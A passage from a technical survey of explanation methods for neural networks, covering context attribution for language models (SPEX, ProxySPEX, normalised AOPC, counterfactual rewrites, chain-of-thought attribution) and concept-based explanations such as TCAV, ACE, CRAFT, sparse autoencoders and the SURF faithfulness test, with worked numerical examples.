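Suppose someone asks where a conference took place, and the context contains two relevant sentences:

- A: "The 2019 conference took place in Lisbon."
- B: "Delegates met in Lisbon in May 2019."

The model answers "Lisbon". The log-probability of this answer is −0.1 if either sentence is visible, or both, and −5.1 if neither is. These numbers are invented. Three kinds of explanation give very different accounts:

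| Method | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | no term |
| Linear surrogate, all four masks | 2.5 | 2.5 | no term |
| Interaction method | 5.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

Leave-one-out is the text version of occlusion. It gives both sentences zero, as if the model had ignored the context. The linear surrogate correctly shows that both matter, but it predicts a log-probability of 1.15 for the full context, which is impossible because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. The interaction method gives the exact formula:

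v = −5.1 + 5.0 A + 5.0 B − 5.0 AB

The negative last term means that the second sentence adds nothing once the first is there.

Repetition makes the problem worse for methods that sample masks. If two sentences contain the same information, a quarter of all masks hide both. If ten do, only one mask in 1,024 hides them all, so a sample of 32 masks would miss the model's dependence on them about 97 per cent of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a linear surrogate may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and advise users to check it on masks left out of the fit. But a check on only a few masks would probably miss this case too, because the score would hardly change on those masks either.

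The same problem affects their evidence that few sentences matter. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it alone at least doubled or halved the probability of the statement. By that standard, neither Lisbon sentence counts as relevant.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Interactions are hard to find because there are so many candidates. A review of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of these combinations matter. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as a unit.

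SPEX writes the target score as a Fourier sum over sets of units T:

v(mask) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of visible units in T)

For the Lisbon answer, the constant is −1.35, and the coefficients for A, B and the pair are all −1.25. This contains the same information as the formula above, but small errors in the measured scores cause only small errors in the coefficients. SPEX looks for the large coefficients as follows:

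1. Run the model on a structured family of masks, chosen so that all the possible interactions fall into 256 groups. The results reveal the sum of the coefficients in each group.
2. Repeat the runs with certain units switched between visible and hidden. If a group contains a single strong interaction, its sum changes sign whenever an odd number of that interaction's units were switched. The pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the units, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.
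3. Use the interactions found so far to untangle groups that contain several, and repeat. SPEX uses three different groupings, so interactions that share a group in one may be separate in another.

SPEX works for up to about 1,000 units, whereas earlier interaction methods handled only around 20. Kang and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the model's output (R²) the surrogate explained on 10,000 new random masks per text. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20 per cent better than methods that don't model interactions.

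They also report that SPEX recovered the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering questions in the HotpotQA dataset. In one text of 128 sentences, the three marked sentences formed the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found. This agreement with annotators is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the annotations are a flat list of sentences, so they cannot confirm how the sentences combine.

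Another case is a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The interaction is consistent with that explanation, but it only shows that these words together push the model towards the wrong answer.

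The main drawback is that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold by using another regularity, that strong interactions among several units usually come with strong interactions among fewer of the same units. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80 per cent of the subsets formed by removing one unit from one of the strongest interactions were also among the strongest.

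ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the model's outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests. For n units, ProxySPEX uses α × n × log₂(n) masks, with α between 2 and 8. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 model runs for 100 units, and almost 37,000 for a text of 512 words with α = 8.

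With the same masks, ProxySPEX explained the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than Lasso, and its advantage grew with the number of masks. Lasso stopped improving because it fits a sum of separate effects, which cannot represent interactions however much data it has. With so few masks, SPEX often did worse than Lasso. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier results in which SHAP had an R² below zero, meaning it predicted the outputs worse than their average would. This is partly because the test used random masks, which hide about half the units, while SHAP gives most weight to inputs with nearly all or nearly none of their units hidden.

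ProxySPEX works less well when a combination matters but its parts do not, because the trees have no smaller effect to build on. This isn't a problem for the Lisbon sentences, since each has its own effect. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores, and ProxySPEX may report two hundred interactions.

### Comparing scores across models

Researchers also use perturbation tests to judge whether one language model is easier to explain than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare models this way, and showed that the comparison can mislead even when the explanations are perfect.

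Averaged over every cut-off, comprehensiveness is the AOPC from deleting the highest-ranked words first, and sufficiency is the AOPC from deleting the lowest-ranked first. For any model and input, some order of deletion gives the highest possible AOPC and another gives the lowest. These limits depend on the model, as four toy models with four yes-or-no inputs show. All four output 1 when every input is present:

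| Toy model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The second model scores better than the first only because it relies mainly on one input. In the last two rows, even the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, which is better than the best possible ranking for the "or" model. As with the Lisbon sentences, deleting one of the "or" model's two redundant inputs changes nothing, so its output drops late whatever the explanation.

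Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between its limits:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The best ranking for any of the four models now scores 1. The limits vary just as much in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

Finding the limits requires searching over orders of the words. An exact search tries every order, which is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search builds the orders one word at a time and keeps the best five at each step. For a network of 110 million parameters, the approximate search took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces and about ten minutes for 512. On the AG-News dataset, it had to keep 1,000 orders at each step instead of five.

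The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalisation agree, where 1 means identical (Kendall rank correlation):

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
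| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changes the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods, although sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. On a single text, it rescales every method's score in the same way, so the order of the methods stays the same. Their average scores can still change order because the limits used for rescaling differ from text to text.

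Normalising a score does not correct for flaws in the deletions it is based on. The upper limit comes from the most damaging deletion order the search can find, and that order may do its damage by producing strange text rather than by removing evidence.

### Fluent rewrites

Deleted words are a particular problem for models trained to predict the next token, because their training text had few such gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the words with fluent text instead. They first train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test then has four steps:

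1. Record the predictor's answer, such as "positive", and its second choice, such as "negative".
2. Mask the 10 per cent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the second choice.
4. If the predictor's answer doesn't change, mask another 10 per cent and try again, up to a limit of 50 per cent.

An explanation does better if the answer changes after fewer replacements. To check whether the altered texts were off-distribution, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many the predictor itself found less probable than 99 per cent of the original sentences. The predictor was Gemma-2b, in one version fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. The table gives the range over three explanation methods and, for the first row, three editors:

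| Treatment of the top-ranked words | Off-distribution, fine-tuned | Off-distribution, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Editor rewrites them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd wording, so its probabilities may no longer reveal that a text is unusual. The low figures for the fine-tuned version therefore don't mean that text full of mask tokens is normal.

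For the instruction-tuned version, the choice of replacement affected the ranking of explanation methods. Rankings from different editors correlated at about 0.75 on average, but their correlations with rankings from the other replacements were only 0.48 to 0.57. The agreement between editors shows that the test is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the test is right, because all three editors were trained on the same task in the same way and may share a bias.

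On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the fine-tuned model changed its answer after an average of 33.5 per cent of the words were masked when they were ranked by gradient size. The average was 44.1 per cent with KernelSHAP and 44.6 with a random ranking. For the instruction-tuned version, it was 40.8 per cent with the best method and 44.8 with a random ranking, and on AG-News no method consistently beat random. These figures come from only 200 texts per dataset and count failures to change the answer as 50 per cent, which compresses the differences.

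The test also has the same weakness as painting a cat into a photograph of a dog, because a skilled editor may be able to reverse a review's meaning by writing "not" in place of an unimportant word. The score therefore partly measures how much the editor can change the meaning by replacing the selected words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh themselves mention that the editor might exploit the predictor's shortcuts.

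*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the model's training instead of the test. It calls an explanation faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a given set of changes and the model's training included such changes or prepared it for them. It concludes that perturbation methods fail the second condition because their replacement values are off-distribution. This objection is fair for mask tokens in a model that has never seen them, but too broad for ContextCite, whose changes often leave an ordinary, shorter text.

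### Long contexts and long reasoning

Longer contexts increase the compute every method needs, even those that don't hide anything. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses second derivatives, took 1,230 seconds to explain 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds but lowered AOPC from 0.58 to 0.54. Splitting would be riskier for a question that requires combining distant passages, because they may not appear together in any window.

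Models that reason at length before answering pose a different problem, because the target score keeps their reasoning fixed along with the answer. Suppose a model is asked which *country* hosted the conference, and it writes "The conference was in Lisbon" before answering "Portugal". If we delete both source sentences but keep the model's note, "Portugal" remains almost as probable as before. The sources therefore get scores near zero, even though the note depended on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this failure for statements that follow from earlier ones.

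Scoring the reasoning together with the answer avoids the zero, but the sum then includes every token of the reasoning, so a sentence that affected only the wording of a long digression could outrank the sentence that determined the answer.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the intermediate text. Their method, CAGE, links each generated part to the prompt and to all earlier generated text, with weights that sum to one. Suppose the link from the sources to the note has a weight of 0.9, the link from the note to the answer has 0.8, and the direct link from the sources to the answer has 0.05. The sources' total influence on the answer is then 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77, compared with 0.05 from the direct link alone. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent. However,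 weights that sum to one cannot show that a source counted against the answer, and multiplying them assumes that influence passes along the chain in proportion.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that divides a model's chain of thought into units and estimates how much each one affects the log-probability of later units. The number of runs it needs grows linearly with the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores did better than those of other methods in tests that remove units in order of importance.

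Both methods explain the reasoning the model wrote, but they don't show what it would have written without a given source. It might have reached the same answer in another way. To find out, one must delete the source and have the model respond again. This requires a new response for every mask, and the responses may differ by chance or in wording, so it is easiest when answers are short.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses this kind of test to check models' claims about what influenced them. It compares a model's answers to a multiple-choice question with and without a passage. Before training on such comparisons, the model reported using the passage in 98 per cent of cases where the passage was influential, but also in 65 per cent of cases where it was not. After training, it reported using the passage in 86 to 92 per cent of the influential cases and 21 to 38 per cent of the others.

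Some of the claims in that 65 per cent may be less wrong than they look. If the model had learned the answer in training and the passage also contained it, either source would have been enough, as with the two sentences about Lisbon. Removing the passage would then leave the answer unchanged, and the test would classify the passage as not influential.

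## How do concept-level explanations work?

A heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered, but not what the network recognised there. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap doesn't explain this label. Their method found two influential concepts, which they interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants", and showed where each appeared in the photograph. They suggest that the network had learned both concepts from pictures of shovels, since people often wear ski pants to clear snow, and that it had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers.

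More masking would not have revealed this, because covering the astronaut's legs removes their colour, texture and shape all at once.

### Concepts as directions

To work with concepts, researchers divide the network at one of its layers. The first part, the *encoder* g, turns the image x into a list of activations, and the second part, the *head* h, turns the activations into the target score:

f(x) = h(g(x))

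A concept is a direction in the space of these activations. Moving along it changes many activations at once, in fixed proportions. If a direction stands for "striped", images with stripes should lie further along it than images without. (Concept bottleneck models also use concepts, but they build them into a new network meant to replace the original one, whereas the methods below explain a network that already exists.)

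The choice of layer matters because early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects. An explanation then needs a set of directions and a score for how important each one is. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats these as separate steps, so one can combine any way of finding concepts with any way of scoring them.

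### TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) tests a concept that the user has chosen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use it to ask, for example, whether stripes matter to the class "zebra":

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the encoder, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart.
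3. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is the *concept activation vector* c.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how quickly the "zebra" logit rises as the activations move along c.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it rises.

The fourth step uses the gradient of the head, ∇h:

S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · c

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

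Suppose the layer has only two activations and c = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the photograph counts in favour of "striped". If the gradient for another is (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and it does not. If 80 of 100 photographs count in favour, the TCAV score is 0.80. Only the sign of S matters, so a photograph with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 4. Kim and colleagues mention that the score could also take the size of S into account.

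The method doesn't need many examples. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 pictures of each concept, and "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried.

However, even a random set of images produces a direction, and that direction can get a perfect score. If the head is linear, its gradient is the same for every image, so every direction scores either 0 or 1, and a random one scores 1 about half the time. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. This test removed the concept "dotted" for the class "zebra", despite its high score.

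Passing the test shows that the direction has a consistent effect, which may still be small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and passes easily. The runs also use the same concept images, so they are not independent.

### Checking a concept direction

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, identify three ways in which a concept direction can mislead, and recommend a check for each.

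First, the answer can depend on the layer. In one network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at both. In tests on ImageNet, the influence had the same direction in at most three quarters of the layers for 14 per cent of the combinations of concept and class. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

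A direction can also represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test images, whatever its colour, so they think it unlikely that it used red. But it could still have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without needing it. Either way, the score alone cannot distinguish the effect of red from that of triangles. The recommended check is to calculate the cosine similarity between the two concepts' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

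Finally, a direction may represent "stripes on the left" rather than "stripes" if most of the example images have stripes on the left. In a convolutional network, each activation belongs to a position in the image, so one can map how much each position contributes to the direction. For a concept that should not depend on position, the map should be roughly even.

Nicolson and colleagues show why these checks are necessary with a network that detects melanoma. They tested two sets of concept directions and concluded that neither gives meaningful scores, although many of the scores for medical concepts agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards "malignant", as a doctor would expect. When the contrasting examples were random images, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using images without the feature in question raised this to 60 to 75 per cent, but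 the directions for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other direction, probably because the opposites shared contrasting examples.

### ACE

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and has pictures for. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), from Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, finds candidates by itself:

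1. Take 50 training images of one class and divide each into segments three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The large pieces can contain whole objects, and the small ones textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a normal input, fill the space around it with grey, and run it through the encoder.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, and discard clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
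5. Use the segments in each remaining cluster as the examples for TCAV.

For the class "police van", the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked from that class.

ACE returns groups of segments, and people have to name them. When 30 people looked for the odd one out among six images, they were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with concepts labelled by hand, so the groups were coherent. Participants agreed less on names, with an average of 56 per cent describing a group with the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would explain a prediction quite differently.

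ACE also discards most of its segments, keeping at most 1,000 of the about 7,250 it gets by dividing each of 50 images in three ways. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both fur and grass. A tyre enlarged to fill the image on a grey background is an off-distribution input, so its activations may differ from those of the same tyre on a van.

### ICE and CRAFT

Instead of assigning each piece of an image to one concept, we can describe it as a mixture of several. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, and CRAFT both do this with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collect the activations for many pieces of images in a table A, with one row per piece, and look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

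minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with every entry of U and W at least zero

‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all entries. The columns of W are the concept directions, and each row of U gives how strongly each concept is present in one piece. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only be added, so a piece can be two parts fur and one part grass but not fur minus grass.

For example, suppose a layer has three activations, and the factorisation has found the directions (2, 1, 0), which people interpret as "fur", and (0, 1, 2), which they interpret as "grass". An image with the activations (4, 3, 2) is then exactly two parts fur and one part grass:

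2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2)

If the head is linear and gives the three activations weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 for "dog", the logit is 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, ignoring any constant term. Each part of fur adds 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and each part of grass adds 1.0. Fur therefore contributes 3.0 to this prediction and grass 1.0.

ICE explains predictions this way. Zhang and colleagues prefer to use the last layer before a linear head, where the concept weights are the same for every image. At earlier layers, they have to estimate the weights by averaging the gradient over many images. Real activations never factor exactly into concepts, so the concepts leave part of each prediction unexplained.

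ICE treats each position in the network's grid of activations as a piece. CRAFT uses random rectangular crops, which Fel and colleagues consider safer than ACE's segments because many networks are trained on crops. They take the crops from images that the network assigned to the class, correctly or not, because they want to explain what the network itself classifies as a shovel.

CRAFT can also split a concept that people find hard to interpret into smaller ones. It takes the 10 per cent of crops in which the concept is strongest and factors their activations at an earlier layer. This can help because late layers tend to merge different features of the same class, which an earlier layer may still keep separate. In an odd-one-out test, the smaller concepts raised accuracy among non-experts from 61 to 67 per cent. Experts improved by a similar amount, but their improvement was not statistically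 significant.

CRAFT makes a heatmap of where a concept appears, using the concept's strength as the target score. Any of the earlier methods can produce this heatmap. Occlusion, for instance, would cover each patch and record how much the strength of "fur" falls.

The factorisation has weaknesses of its own. The user has to choose the number of concepts, and the search may find different solutions from different starting points, although Fel and colleagues report little variation between their runs. It also ignores the head. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, point out that two sets of activations can be almost identical and still lead to different predictions. If the head gave one activation a weight of 100, an error of only 0.05 in that activation would change the logit by 5. FACE therefore adds a second term to what the factorisation minimises:

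½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the class probabilities that the head produces from the original activations with those it produces from the reconstructed activations. λ sets the weight of this difference.

### Sparse autoencoders

The factorisations above describe thousands of activations with a few dozen concepts at most. A *sparse autoencoder* goes the other way, and learns a dictionary with more directions than the layer has activations, of which only a few are active for any one input. It is a small network trained to reproduce the activations a:

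z = ReLU(Ea + b)

minimise ‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the concept directions, z gives how strongly each is active, and E and b are learned weights. The last term penalises activity, so most entries of z are zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) can be written as three times the first direction plus four times the second, or as five times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second only 5λ, so training favours a single active concept. The penalty also reduces that concept's strength slightly below 5, a known side effect of this design.

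In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) describe sparse autoencoders as a promising and scalable way to find concepts in large language models, and note recent attempts to apply them to images. Researchers usually train one dictionary of concepts on varied inputs rather than one per class, so the same concept can appear in explanations of many outputs. But a large dictionary gives researchers far more concepts to name, which they usually do by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

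*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* recasts the concept-finding step of ACE, ICE and CRAFT as dictionary learning, in which each set of activations is a mixture of entries from a dictionary. Sparse autoencoders fit the same description. The methods differ in which mixtures they allow:

| Way of finding concepts | Mixtures it allows |
|---|---|
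| Clustering (ACE) | One concept at a time |
| Non-negative factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | Positive amounts of several concepts from a short list |
| Sparse autoencoder | Positive amounts of a few concepts from a very long list |

### Perturbing concepts to measure their importance

Since a concept can be present without affecting the output, researchers also have to measure its importance. Several methods measure it with the same procedure as RISE or SHAP, but hide concepts instead of regions.

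CRAFT multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the head on them. It repeats this with many sets of random numbers M and records how much the output Y varies. The importance of concept i is its *total Sobol index*:

importance(i) = E[ Var(Y | all of M except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every concept except i is held fixed. In the dog example, Y = 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ scales the fur and M₂ the grass. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so fur contributes 9/12 to the variance of Y and grass contributes 1/12. Dividing each by the total, 10/12, gives indices of 0.9 for fur and 0.1 for grass.

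The same image and head therefore produce several different answers about how much each concept counts:

| Measure | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in the head (ICE, whole class) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to this prediction (ICE) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Total Sobol index (CRAFT) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

TCAV gives both concepts a perfect score because more of either would raise the logit. The Sobol index makes fur look nine times as important as grass, although fur contributes only three times as much, because variance depends on the square of the contribution. Squaring also removes the sign, so grass would still get 0.1 if it lowered the logit by 1.

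The word "total" means the index includes interactions. If the output were the product M₁ × M₂, so that each concept mattered only when the other was present, both would have an index of 4/7. The two indices add to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction.

ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), divides such interactions instead of counting them twice. As Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the method first searches for directions that together preserve as much of the network's accuracy as possible. To measure this, it trains a small network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, then runs the original head on the result. The *completeness* of the set of concepts is the resulting accuracy above chance, divided by the original network's accuracy above chance. ConceptSHAP then calculates each concept's Shapley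 value, using completeness in place of the target score v.

Suppose the completeness is 0 without any concepts, 0.6 with fur alone, 0.2 with grass alone and 0.7 with both. Fur adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 0.55. Grass adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its importance is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.7, the completeness with both concepts, as Shapley values should.

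These tests also have the problem of replacement values. Setting a concept's strength to zero may not remove all the information the network holds about it, and the rebuilt activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. Kumar and Ahuja make both objections to deleting concepts.

### One class or one prediction

Many concept scores describe a class and can't explain a single prediction. TCAV and ACE summarise many images of one class, and ConceptSHAP measures accuracy over a dataset. Jerseys may be the most important concept for "basketball" overall, but they can't explain why a model gives that label to a photo of a ball on an empty court.

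TCAV calculates a value S(x) for each image, which measures how the class score would change if the activations moved towards the concept, not whether the concept is present. For the class "zebra", a photograph of a horse could have a large positive S(x) for "striped" even though the horse has no stripes, because adding them would make it look more like a zebra. A gradient differs from a contribution in a linear model in the same way.

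ICE and CRAFT can explain both a class and a single prediction. The directions and their overall importance describe the class, while the strengths in one image show which concepts are present there, and the heatmaps show where. Fel and colleagues tested how much the combination helps people predict a classifier's answers, using Ribeiro and colleagues' photographs of wolves and huskies. Averaged over three sessions, the participants' accuracy was:

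| Explanation shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Occlusion | 75% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 94% |

Here, knowing both which concept the network used and where it appeared in the image helped people more than knowing either alone. But when people had to tell red foxes from kit foxes, those who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw none. The study measured usefulness, which depends on the people and the task as well as the explanation.

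### Explain Any Concept

Explain Any Concept, a method from 2023, falls between region-level and concept-level explanations. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a neural network, to outline the objects in a photograph, and treats each outlined object or part as a unit. It then estimates each unit's Shapley value for the prediction, using a simple surrogate so that the full network has to run fewer times.

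For the dog photograph from earlier sections, such a tool might outline the whole dog and the grass. Their Shapley values would be 0.825 and 0.025, the same scores LIME's equally weighted fit gave when the dog was one region. The calculation is ordinary SHAP, but a reader may find "the dog" easier to understand than superpixels that cut across its outline.

These units are concepts in a weaker sense than the directions in TCAV or CRAFT. Each unit belongs to one image, so the method does not link the dog in one photograph to the dog in another. The units also come from a different network, which may divide the scene differently from the network being explained. Because the method hides whole objects, it cannot separate properties that occupy the same place, such as a tiger's stripes and its colour.

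## Are concept-level explanations faithful?

Researchers test concept-level explanations in two main ways. One is to delete concepts in order of claimed importance and record how quickly the prediction deteriorates, as they do with the regions of a heatmap. The other is to use a surrogate to rebuild the network's output from the explanation, then measure how far the result is from the real output. The same method can score very differently on the two tests. CRAFT does fairly well when its concepts are deleted, but hardly better than a random explanation when a surrogate rebuilds the probabilities.

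### Deleting a concept

Everyone knows what it means to cover a dog's head, but it is less clear what it means to remove "fur" from a list of activations. The image in the previous section had the activations (4, 3, 2), made up of two parts fur (2, 1, 0) and one part grass (0, 1, 2), and a "dog" logit of 4.0. Here are three reasonable ways to remove the fur:

| Way of removing fur | Activations left | "Dog" logit | Fall |
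|---|---|---|---|
| Set its strength to zero | (0, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Set its strength to an average value, say 0.5 | (1, 1.5, 2) | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Remove everything that lies along the fur direction | (−0.4, 0.8, 2) | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The last method also removes some of the grass, because the two directions overlap. It leaves a negative activation, which a layer ending in ReLU can never produce. With any of the three methods, the network may still represent fur along another direction that the concept method did not find.

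Kumar and Ahuja found that nearly every concept method came with its own deletion test. Scores from these tests are not comparable because the tests remove concepts in different ways. ACE covers a concept's segments with grey, and CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero. MCD, which represents each concept by several directions instead of one, fills the segments with generated content. Its successor, HU-MCD, masks them in a way that reduces the gap's effect on the network. CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition, has one test that greys out pixels and another that sets some of the network's weights to zero.

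Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion is too unreliable to use at all. Their objection is sound in principle, but they base it on research into heatmaps and do not measure how much the same problems matter for concepts, so its practical importance is unknown.

### Rebuilding the output

Two concept methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, already came with a surrogate. ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the network's own head on them. ConceptSHAP's test is its completeness score, for which a small trained network rebuilds the activations. Kumar and Ahuja object to both tests for three reasons. First, no reader could do these calculations mentally, so the surrogate may succeed where a reader would not. Second, neither test uses the concept importances, although the explanation shows them to the reader. Third, both tests cover only the correct or top-ranked class.

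Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), simply multiplies and adds. For class i,

ŷ_i = Σ α_{i,k} × s_{i,k}, summed over the concepts k of that class

Here s_{i,k} is the strength of the concept in the image and α_{i,k} is its importance. With the weights from the earlier example, fur and grass give 1.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 = 4.0, which is exactly the "dog" logit. SURF then measures two errors:

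logit error = average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all images and classes

probability error = average over images of ½ Σ |p_i − p̂_i|, summed over all classes

The probability error is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network gives "dog", "wolf" and "fox" probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the surrogate gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the error is 0.20. Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because a mistake on the predicted class barely changes an average over 101 logits, while the probabilities can look right even if the logits of the unlikely classes are badly wrong.

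To compare SURF with the older tests, they needed explanations whose relative faithfulness was known. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The *perfect* explanation is the final layer itself. It has one concept per class, whose direction is the direction of that class's weights and whose importance is their length. A partly random explanation keeps these directions but draws the importances at random, and a fully random one draws both at random. The table gives the probability error over ten runs, where lower is better:

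| Test | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
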